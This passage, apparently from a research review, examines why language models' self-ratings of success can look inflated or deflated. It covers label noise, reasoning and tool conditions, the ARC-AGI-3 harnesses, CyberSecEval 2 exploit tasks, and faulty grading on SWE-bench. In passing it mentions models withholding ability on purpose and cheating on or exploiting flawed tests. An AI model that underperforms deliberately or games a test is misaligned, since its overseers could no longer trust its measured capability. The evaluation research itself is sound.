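The model made the wrong decision on 21% of the 490 test questions. It attempted only 0.6 percentage points more questions than it could solve, so the two kinds of error were almost evenly split. It attempted about 53 questions that it couldn't solve and delegated about 50 that it could. A model that attempted every question would have made the right decision slightly more often, 81.8% of the time, but it would have attempted 18 points more than it could solve. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of giving examples to copy, made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

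Noise in the labels explains little of this. If a fresh set of five attempts gives a question the "self-solve" label with probability π, two such sets give it different labels with probability 2π(1 − π). Yang and colleagues estimated π for each question from 32 attempts and found that two sets of labels for the original Qwen3-4B would differ on 4.3% of the mathematics questions. A judge who knew π for every question would still be wrong on between 2.15% and 4.3% of them. If the trained model's labels are about as noisy, noise accounts for at most about 4 of the 21 points.

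### Before or after the answer

The right criterion also depends on what the model has already produced when it rates itself. Finlay and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, trained models to give one rating before they start reasoning and another after they have answered. Like Kadavath and colleagues with P(IK) and P(True), they gave the two ratings different criteria: the share of correct answers among 32 attempts for the in-advance rating, and the correctness of the answer just given for the after-the-fact rating. (Putting the first rating ahead of the reasoning is an alternative to setting the reasoning budget to zero, as Barkan and colleagues did.)

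In one example, a model is told that one person catches flu and 196 people are infected after two rounds, and is asked how many people each infected person infects per round. Before starting, it rated its chance of solving the problem at 80%. It then set up the wrong equation, found no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and lowered its rating to 30%. The correct answer is 13, so the second rating was 30 points too high for that answer. One failure isn't enough to judge the first rating, because a model with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five.

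For a rating r and an outcome c that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected squared error of an in-advance rating is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average squared error between a model's ratings and single outcomes includes both the model's own error and chance variation between attempts. A model that correctly rates a task at 30% has no error of its own, but comparing its rating with single outcomes still gives an average squared error of 0.21. Comparing the rating with the success rate over many attempts removes the part due to chance.

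A single outcome is more accurately called a noisy target for an in-advance rating, though Finlay and colleagues treat it as the wrong one. The rating r = p minimises the expression above, so over enough questions a model should learn the same rating from single outcomes.

Comparing an after-the-fact rating with the success rate is a more serious mistake. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task, happens to find the solution, checks it and rates it at 95%. The rating is 5 points too low for that answer, which is correct, but it appears 65 points too high against the success rate. The average gap across all attempts is the same with either target, because the success rate is the average of the outcomes. But the choice of target affects whether each after-the-fact rating counts as too high or too low, and so changes their measured calibration.

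To test their rule, Finlay and colleagues trained another version of each model with the targets swapped. On mathematics problems like those used in training, the swapped version of the 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the matched version, 2.4 points against 2.8, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the 30-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problems, the matched version was clearly better calibrated, at 2.2 points against 8.7. The matched versions of both models also had lower calibration error on three sets of unfamiliar questions.

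However, these scores cover only the ratings given after answering. The larger model's ratings before answering were much worse, based on a calculation from the reported averages for right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Success rate | Mean rating before | Gap before | Mean rating after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 82% | 93% | +11 | 83% | +1 |
| GPQA (science) | 58% | 89% | +31 | 59% | +1 |
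| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 89% | +32 | 68% | +11 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5% | 88% | +83 | 45% | +40 |

Before reasoning, the model gave itself roughly a 90% chance of success on everything, including a test on which it got one answer in twenty right. Training on the correct target evidently didn't make these ratings accurate. The smaller model's ratings before reasoning were more accurate. Its mean rating on the mathematics problems was 75%, 3 points below its success rate, but on SimpleQA its mean rating was still more than 30 points too high.

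The larger model trained on the in-advance rating alone for 100 steps, compared with 400 for the smaller model. Finlay and colleagues added this period because the in-advance ratings otherwise collapsed to a handful of values. All attempts at a question share the same target, so if the model gives similar ratings on each attempt, the rewards barely differ and it has little to learn from. Finlay and colleagues chose the length of the period for each model based on when its ratings became varied enough, so the shorter period isn't necessarily the cause of the larger gaps.

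### Ratings from a model that has seen the answer

In the self-accuracy task of *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, the model sees a question with the official answer and estimates the probability that its own answer would be correct. This self-rating is neither in-advance nor after-the-fact in the usual sense. The criterion is the share of correct answers the model gives when asked the question five times without the official answer.

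Because the model can see the official answer, it has to predict what it would have said rather than work out what is right. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 answered "not enough information" all five times to the question about two men in a clothing store. When rating itself, it could see that the official answer named one of the men, and it recognised in its reasoning that it might choose "not enough information", yet it put its chance of matching the official answer at 60%. Five attempts give only a rough success rate, but a model with a 60% chance would fail all five only 1% of the time, so this rating was almost certainly too high.

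Showing the model the official answer also lets its self-rating account for disagreements over marking. Without the official answer, a model may rate itself highly and be marked wrong because it treats a different answer as correct. Part of the gap between its rating and its score then comes from that disagreement.

Ratings were only slightly more accurate when the model could see the answer. The task scores each rating as 1 minus the squared difference between the rating and the success rate, and across six leading models the mean score was 0.789 with the answer shown and 0.759 with it hidden. Changing only the reply format lowered the score to 0.762, so even that small difference may have little to do with the answer. The scoring also penalizes large errors lightly, so Opus 4.7 scored 0.64 out of 1 for a rating that was off by 60 percentage points.

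Self-ratings from this task shouldn't be pooled with ordinary forecasts, because a user who asks whether a model can answer a question usually doesn't have the answer to show the model.

### Measuring again after training

Training a model to rate itself can change its abilities, so a score from before the training may be the wrong criterion. Yang and colleagues found that with the simplest method, which trains a model to output just the label "self-solve" or "delegate", models kept an average of 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science.

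Individual models varied widely around these averages. In mathematics, the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters kept 89% and 84%, while the other four kept between 2% and 13%. In science, the best model kept about half and the worst kept less than 1%.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems, and training teaches it to predict that score. If it keeps 33.7% of its performance after training, it now solves 27%. Its self-rating of 80% matches the old score but is 53 points above the new one.

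Yang and colleagues observed this kind of divergence while training Qwen3-4B on science questions. During label-only training, the model's choices increasingly matched its original labels, so its self-assessment was improving by the old criterion. But the choices matched fresh labels less and less, because the model's ability to answer had collapsed after the first pass through the data. With reinforcement learning, the match with both sets of labels improved. Models trained that way performed at about 101% of their original level in mathematics and 102% in science.

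A model's average could stay the same even if it became able to answer some questions and unable to answer others. Yang and colleagues checked for this in mathematics and coding by labelling every question before and after reinforcement learning. The labels changed on 4.5% of questions, which is no more than the 5.4% expected by chance if the model had not changed. The test ruled out only extra changes of more than about 2 to 3 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

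Old labels can also work well enough during training if the training changes the model little. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* trained models using adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model), mostly on labels collected once at the start. Refreshing the labels during training made no significant difference. The paper still measured each trained model's actual behaviour again when evaluating it.

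Training can also raise a model's ability, and accurate ratings then look inflated when compared with its old score. Finlay and colleagues rewarded both correct answers and accurate ratings, and their larger model's success rate on mathematics rose from 75% to 82%. Its after-the-fact ratings averaged 83%, which is 8 points above the old score but only 1 point above the new one.

Yax and colleagues used adapters that turned each model into a dedicated rater that could no longer answer questions. The rater had no success rate of its own to measure, so they had to compare its ratings with the original model's success rate. That is the right criterion for a rater that predicts what the original model will do, but whether its ratings are still self-ratings depends on whether the model counts as the same system with and without the adapters.

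## Prompts, tools and the effort spent on drawing out performance

Even after a tester fixes the number of attempts and how to count them, a model's success rate depends on the wording of the task, how much the model may write before it answers, and the software it works in. These choices can change a score by tens of points, as much as the gaps that researchers interpret as inflated self-ratings.

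### Wording and worked examples

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so any change to the prompt can change the answer. Worked examples show the model what kind of answer the tester wants and how to lay it out, so the grading program rejects fewer correct answers for being in the wrong format. An instruction to work step by step makes the model write out intermediate results, which it can use in later steps.

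*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers discovered these effects. In 2022, Wei and colleagues raised scores in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning by giving models examples with the reasoning written out, and Kojima and colleagues showed that a short phrase could prompt such reasoning without any examples. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that open models could be highly sensitive to changes in a prompt's format that did not change its meaning. Many newer models reason before they answer regardless of the prompt, so these results may not apply to them.

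More recent measurements differ on how much wording matters. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, running each prompt three times. Mean accuracy ranged from 36% with the worst prompt to 54% with the best. Some of that range is luck, because the standard error of a three-run average was about 3 points, and noise of that size would put the best of 17 equally good prompts about 10 points above the worst. The range is still evidence of a real effect, but one smaller than 18 points. Elaborate prompts didn't reliably help, and very short ones did about as well as several that prescribed a structure for the reasoning.

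Luck can also inflate the best prompt's score when it is used as the elicited performance. If all 17 prompts had a true accuracy of 45%, the highest score would still be about 50% by chance. A self-rating of 50% would then look exactly right, although it would be 5 points too high for every prompt. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this error.

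Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that prompt wording had almost no effect on scores across 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. Eight reasoning models answered under three prompts: a bare question, an instruction to act as an expert tutor and eliminate each wrong option, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better prompt to help, but two small models that scored between 56% and 64% showed no significant difference either. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of these small models had scored between 53% and 70% depending on the prompt, but that difference disappeared on the larger set.

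The instruction to reply with only a letter probably did not hurt performance, because these models still reasoned before replying. The same instruction would stop an older model from reasoning at all.

An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, gave models each problem in two wordings with the same logical structure. Accuracy was similar for both, but some weaker models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, got both versions right noticeably less often than they got either one right. Some of this gap may be sampling noise, because a model can also answer the same wording differently the second time. The newest and strongest models were steadier, so researchers testing them can probably worry less about wording and more about the conditions below.

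### Reasoning budget

Ku also switched off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logic questions. Suppose a model rates itself at 94% and scores 98% with reasoning but 90% without. Its self-rating would look 4 points too low against the first score and 4 points too high against the second.

Instructing a model to reason can lower its score if the reply length is tightly limited. One prompt in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) instructs the model to think step by step and put its answer on the last line, with a limit of 256 tokens for the whole reply. A model that needs 300 tokens of working reaches the limit before it answers, so the grader can't mark it correct.

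### Tools: the CyberSecEval 2 case

CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024, tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws in programs. One part covers buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with only an input that would exploit the flaw. It couldn't write out any reasoning or run the program to check its answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence at that stage.

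Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the test with an agent that could reason at length and take up to 16 steps. It had a code browser, Python and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. An exploit may need a number converted exactly into binary, and Python does this more reliably than a model working from memory. The debugger lets the model see why an input failed and correct one that nearly worked. A separate program then checked each proposed solution.

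The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores and the gap for an invented self-rating, a forecast that it would score 0.60.

| Conditions | Score | Gap for a forecast of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, Meta's result | 0.05 | +0.55 |
| Original prompt, rerun, one attempt | 0.02 | +0.58 |
| Original prompt, rerun, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Reasoning and tools, one attempt | 0.71 | −0.11 |
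| Reasoning and tools, best of 10 attempts | 1.00 | −0.40 |

Glazunov and Brand describe an improvement of up to 20 times, from Meta's result of 0.05 to 1.00. That figure combines the effects of the tools and reasoning with those of extra attempts. On one attempt, the score was 0.71, about 14 times Meta's result. The scores are not quite success rates, because an input of nearly the right length earned half marks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports the 0.71 as the model exploiting 71% of the flaws, but that score could include partial solutions.

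The same tools barely helped a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose best-of-20 score was 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 with the tools. To use them, an agent has to request the right code, write a working Python script, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models seldom managed all of this in one run. In a second set of tasks that required an input that crashed the program, Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score was 0.28 without the tools and 0.26 with them.

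A missing instruction was a bigger obstacle for Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the smaller models. The benchmark's prompt left out the fact that the task required exploiting a flaw in memory. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the model's best-of-20 score with tools rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, so its earlier score partly measured whether it could guess the task.

### The harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

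ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, where the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores on the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The harnesses differed in what they kept from one request to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, kept only the notes that Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

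OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of early moves. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

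Suppose Astra had forecast that it would score 85%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Gap | Provider Adapter score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | +22.3 | 98.6% | −13.6 |
| High | 54.8% | +30.2 | 99.9% | −14.9 |
| Low | 17.5% | +67.5 | 98.0% | −13.0 |
| None | 35.2% | +49.8 | 96.7% | −11.7 |

The two headline scores also came from different reasoning effort settings, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. With both harnesses at the high setting, the gap grows to 45 points. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. More reasoning didn't always help in the Standard harness, where Astra did better with none than with a little.

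These gaps are meaningful only if the model is forecasting its benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with people, and OpenAI notes that models aren't told this. A model asked for its chance of finishing a game would be estimating something other than its score.

Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter is closer to how many people use the model, because OpenAI also uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so the higher score is not simply the product of special effort. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that score, but its point about ordinary use is fair. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions,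 and now reports both results.

Scores reported without their test conditions can mislead people about progress as well as self-ratings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure as a sign that the model had reached the top of the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large improvement.

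### Fine-tuning and encouragement

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further, usually on examples of the task. It can teach a missing skill or a better habit, but it can also damage other abilities, as it did in the label-only training by Yang and colleagues. (Testers also use it to recover ability that a model is withholding.)

Extra training doesn't always raise the score much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes attempts to use fine-tuning and extra computation to make gpt-oss, an open-weights model from OpenAI, better at hacking. The gains were at most about four percentage points. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a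 promising approach.

Sometimes a model does poorly because it stops trying, and encouragement may then be enough. An independent researcher reported informal tests on a web forum, using 12 multiplication problems with numbers of three to 14 digits. The researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate its confidence in each problem and then solve them. Its confidence started at 92% and fell below 0.5% for the longest problems, and it solved four before giving up. The researcher then told it that another copy had solved all 12, ordered it to attempt every problem, and required it to reach the same answer by two methods. It solved all 12, though its stated confidence in the harder half stayed under 1%.

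The model's first set of ratings averages about 19%, which is 14 points below the 33% it solved at first and 81 points below the 100% it solved with the longer prompt. If the result is right, the model underrated itself, and better elicitation makes the underrating look far worse.

The evidence is thin, however. The researcher ran each prompt four times, threw out the most unusual run and averaged the other three, which can hide failures. The researcher also refined the prompts on the same 12 problems used to report success. The model's ratings were unstable too. When asked for its confidence and told to "prove it", the model gave 15% to 25% for nine-digit numbers, although a very similar request had produced less than 0.5%. The tests suggest that giving up can lower a model's score, but they can't show how much ability models in general leave unused.

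### How often papers state their conditions

A researcher who wants to compare a self-rating with a published score needs to know how that score was obtained. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked how often papers report this. They searched a large index of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task in areas such as medicine, law, education or coding. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and also from the full text when it was available (4,766 papers). Two people coded a sample to check the extraction.

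| Condition | Share of relevant full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.18% |

Only 36 of 3,052 papers stated every applicable setting, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Among abstracts on models capable of reasoning, only 2.2% mentioned whether reasoning was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

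Gringras and Salahshoor also found that papers tend to test outdated models. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available, on an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give a test date, so they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that stated a date, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The finding that papers test outdated models is therefore much more secure than the estimate of how far behind those models are.

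To show how omissions could add up, they trace a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% down to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning. The total drop is an illustration rather than a measurement, because six of the nine steps are interpolated from other comparisons and the three measured steps also switch to an older model.

The audit can't show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the tests. A paper that doesn't mention tools may have used them. The sample of full texts also overrepresents medicine and education. But a missing setting is a problem for someone studying self-ratings even if the score is sound, because they can't put the same setting in the rating question. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist and estimate that its three core items would take about two sentences in most papers.

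### Where elicitation should stop

Testers could always try another prompt or tool, or train the model further. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. If the criterion is the best score anyone could reach, a defender of the model can answer any charge of inflation by saying that the testers didn't try hard enough. But a bad prompt may make an accurate self-rating look inflated if the criterion is the first score a tester happens to get. For example, a forecast of 0.70 by GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tasks would have looked far too high before it had tools, but it scored 0.71 with them.

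The first worry is easy to exaggerate, because more effort doesn't always raise scores much. Tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores greatly, but fine-tuning hardly raised those of gpt-oss. If a model rates itself at 80% and still scores 20% after a serious effort to help it, it has probably overrated itself, even though nobody can prove that it could not reach 80%.

Testers could keep trying to improve a model's score until it levels off, but this finds only the limit of the method they are using. Glazunov and Brand expected scores under the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts a model had, because every solution they saw under that prompt earned only half marks. A tester who stopped there would have missed the 1.00 that GPT-4 Turbo reached with tools.

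Competition can bring in methods that one team wouldn't think of. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, proposes having teams compete to get the best performance from AI on a task, and reports on two hacking contests run this way. But the result depends on who enters and how long they have, so a contest with a larger prize might produce a higher score.

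A fixed budget is more practical. The tester decides in advance how much money, computation and staff time to spend on elicitation, then reports the best score together with the budget. The choice of budget is arbitrary unless it matches what a particular group of users would spend. Even so, it replaces the open-ended question of what the model could do with one the tester can answer, namely what a given amount of effort achieved.

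### Naming the conditions in the question

The proposed way to resolve the dispute is to state the conditions in the rating question and measure performance under the same conditions. Any gap between the rating and the measured performance is then rating error, apart from noise and marking mistakes. This approach doesn't require finding the model's best performance.

Some testers already report enough detail to write such a question. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government bodies from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on hacking challenges. Their standard runs used a temperature of 0.7, ten samples per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to Python and the command line. A matching question would ask for the model's chance of solving the challenge in a single run with those tools and that limit. The testers would use the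 ten samples to estimate that chance, rather than count them as ten tries at the challenge.

Describing the harness when asking a model to forecast its score could reveal differences in self-judgment that a vaguer question would miss. Suppose two models score exactly as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, with 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Both forecast 85% when the question doesn't mention the harness. When the question describes it, the first model still forecasts 85% each time, which is 22 points too high for the Standard harness and 15 too low for the Provider Adapter. The second forecasts 65% and 98%, each within about 2 points of its actual score.

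A model that is told the test conditions may not understand how they affect its performance. OpenAI's staff were puzzled by Sol's low scores until they examined the harness, so a model that reads a one-sentence description of it may do no better. If the model then overestimated its score, it would still be wrong, but about the effect of lost memory rather than its skill at puzzles. Letting it play a few games in the harness before it forecasts its score on new ones would help to separate the two kinds of error. A large gap between forecast and score that remained after practice would be better evidence that the model overrates its skill.

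A rating question also can't describe every detail of the setup. Few testers would think to mention, for example, that a harness drops old messages after 175,000 characters. Testers can avoid having to describe the setup by asking for the rating inside the harness, with the same instructions and tools that the model will use for the task. Suvarna and colleagues could have done this for their terminal tasks, where the rating question didn't specify the harness.

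Self-ratings can still be inflated when the rating and the test assume the same conditions. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment were given the conditions and still forecast too much success. This is stronger evidence of inflation than a larger gap between forecast and result on a question that left the conditions open.

If researchers have already collected ratings with a vague question, they can compute the gap under the least and most favourable conditions that the question could reasonably cover. An 85% forecast lies between Astra's two scores, so it is not clearly too high or too low. By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's ratings on the terminal tasks were far too high in all four harnesses.

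## Faulty grading, broken tests, contamination and cheating

Even when a rating question and a test assume the same conditions, the success rate can be wrong because the marks are wrong. A grader may reject correct answers or accept bad ones. A model may also earn a good mark by remembering a published solution or exploiting a flaw in the test. Rejecting correct work lowers the success rate and makes self-ratings look inflated, while crediting a model with work it couldn't do, or didn't do, raises the success rate and hides inflation.

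| Fault | Measured success | Apparent inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct answers in unexpected wording | Too low | Too large |
| Tests demand details that the task never mentioned | Too low | Too large |
| Tests are too weak to catch wrong work | Too high | Too small |
| The model saw the test items in training | Too high | Too small |
| The tester counts cheating as success | Too high | Too small |

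Let A be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and l the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured success = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)l.

Suppose grading marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 82%, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 26%. If both models rate themselves accurately, the stronger one appears to overrate itself by 8 points and the weaker one to underrate itself by 6. Equal error rates like these therefore can't explain why weaker models often show larger gaps between their self-ratings and their scores.

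### Marking answers against a list

Exact-match grading counts an answer as correct only if it matches an entry on a list of reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested this grading method by having DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model answer general-knowledge questions and state how likely each answer was to be correct. Human annotators checked 180 of the answers and judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Nearly all of the other 39 were refusals.

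Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that human markers judged correct, and accepted none of the wrong ones. The success rate on all 141 answers was therefore 82% by human marking and 48% by exact match. A mean self-rating of 82% would look accurate by human marking and 34 points too high by exact match.

Many rejected answers were paraphrases or correct answers missing from the list. Some lists were also faulty. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference answer included only the end. Looser matching, which accepts any answer containing a reference answer, cut the wrongly rejected answers from 48 to 19 but also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones.

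These errors can also make a good set of self-ratings look worse than a bad one. Researchers often adjust a model's stated confidence with a curve fitted to past marks. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, the curve turns 90% into 60%. A curve fitted to exact-match marks lowers confidence too far, because many of the answers marked wrong were correct.

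In the pilot study, the researchers used exact-match marks to fit adjustments to the models' confidence on 107 questions, and to choose the best adjustment for each model and question set on another 48. They then compared the adjusted and raw confidence on the 141 answers using the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between confidence and marks (lower is better). The adjusted confidence scored 0.239 better than the raw confidence under exact-match marking, but 0.103 worse under human marking (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

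One answer shows how the order can reverse. The answer was correct, but exact match marked it wrong. The model's raw confidence was 1.00, and an adjustment lowered it to 0.72. Against the exact-match mark of 0, the squared errors are 1.00 for the raw figure and 0.52 for the adjusted one, so the adjustment looks better. Against the human mark of 1, they are 0 and 0.08, so the raw figure is better. In general, marking a correct answer wrong shifts the difference in squared error by twice the gap between the two confidence figures, always in favour of the lower one. All of exact match's errors in the pilot were of this kind, so their effects added up rather than cancelling out.

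The adjusted figures could lead users to reject most correct answers. About 82 of every 100 answers were correct. Suppose a user accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. With the adjusted figures instead of the raw ones, the user would accept 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 answers, and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones.

The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the procedure with 255 new questions. Under human marking of 144 test answers, the adjusted figures were worse than the raw ones by 0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The interval excluded zero only when refusals counted as failures. There is therefore stronger evidence that exact match rejects many correct answers than that it reverses the ranking of confidence figures.

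The researchers also compared graders on a separate set of answers from older question-answering systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table applies the error rates they found to a hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and rates itself at 60%. Some graders give partial credit, so the middle columns show the average credit lost on correct answers and given to wrong ones.

| Grader | Credit lost on correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers | Measured success | Gap |
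|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% | 11% | +49 |
| Answer contains a reference | 28.4% | 5.8% | 45% | +15 |
| Language model with the reference list | 19.8% | 2.7% | 49% | +11 |
| BEM, a trained matching model | 15.3% | 39.5% | 67% | −7 |
| FactForm, the researchers' own grader | 8.2% | 7.3% | 58% | +2 |

FactForm does better partly because it looks up facts on Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the list. But the error rates may not hold for other answers. Exact match rejected 82% of correct answers here but 42% in the pilot, probably because the pilot's models were told to answer concisely. A tester who relies on an automatic grader should therefore have people check a sample of the tested models' answers and estimate both error rates from it.

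### Questions on which people disagree

More careful marking doesn't help when a question has no single accepted answer. Whether one sentence implies another can depend on how a reader interprets them, and datasets usually settle such cases by majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 people say yes, and a model also says yes, with 95% confidence. The answer is correct by majority vote, so the model's confidence is 5 points too low. If the confidence should instead match the chance that a randomly chosen person would agree, it is 25 points too high.

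*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in classifiers, programs that assign each item to one of a few categories. In a simulation that included items whose labels split 70–30, the researchers adjusted the classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels. Its calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points, but its error against the full spread of labels rose from 6.26 to 9.64.

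Tao and colleagues also used real human judgements from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. When they fitted the same kind of adjustment to the majority label, two classifiers still had calibration errors of 10.6 and 11.6 points against the spread of human labels. When they fitted it to one randomly drawn label per item instead, the errors fell to 2.8 and 3.2 points. Researchers can therefore correct for disagreement with just one label per item, as long as they keep the individual labels.

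These were confidence scores from classifiers, not statements by language models about their own ability, but the criterion is ambiguous in the same way. A question that asks a model to rate itself on disputed items should state whether "correct" means agreeing with the majority or with a single expert. Marking by majority doesn't always raise a model's score. In the example, a model that gives the minority answer gets no credit, although 30% of people agree with it.

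### Tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used, grade a model's code by running tests on it instead of matching answers against a list. But the tests, which the model never sees, usually come from the project's own fix for the problem, so they may check for details specific to that fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

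The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. A model could repair the fault correctly, choose another name and fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one original code change repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested all three.

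OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500. If a model fixed all 82 correctly but failed them because of the flaws, its true success rate would be about 16 points higher than its score, which is the most these problems could account for in a gap measured on the full benchmark.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this kind of error much less often in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Project maintainers examined 31 fixes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of those problems. The two findings are compatible, because METR did not select problems that a strong model kept failing. One in 27 is also a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate as high as about 19%.

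OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

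Some faults in the broken tasks lower the measured success rate, and others raise it. Overly strict tests reject correct fixes, and vague or misleading task descriptions leave models no fair chance of passing. But some tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. So if 30% of tasks are broken, the measured success rate isn't necessarily 30 points too low.

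OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so an independent check is useful. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes one person's audit of the full set, which estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it counts only tasks that models can't fairly solve.

### How far broken tasks could shrink a gap

The audits make it possible to estimate how much of a known gap broken tasks could explain. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 73% success for finished fixes but achieved 35%. Suppose that 30% of the tasks could not be passed and that the model's forecasts were the same, on average, for broken and sound tasks. All 35 successes then came from 70 sound tasks, so the success rate on sound tasks was

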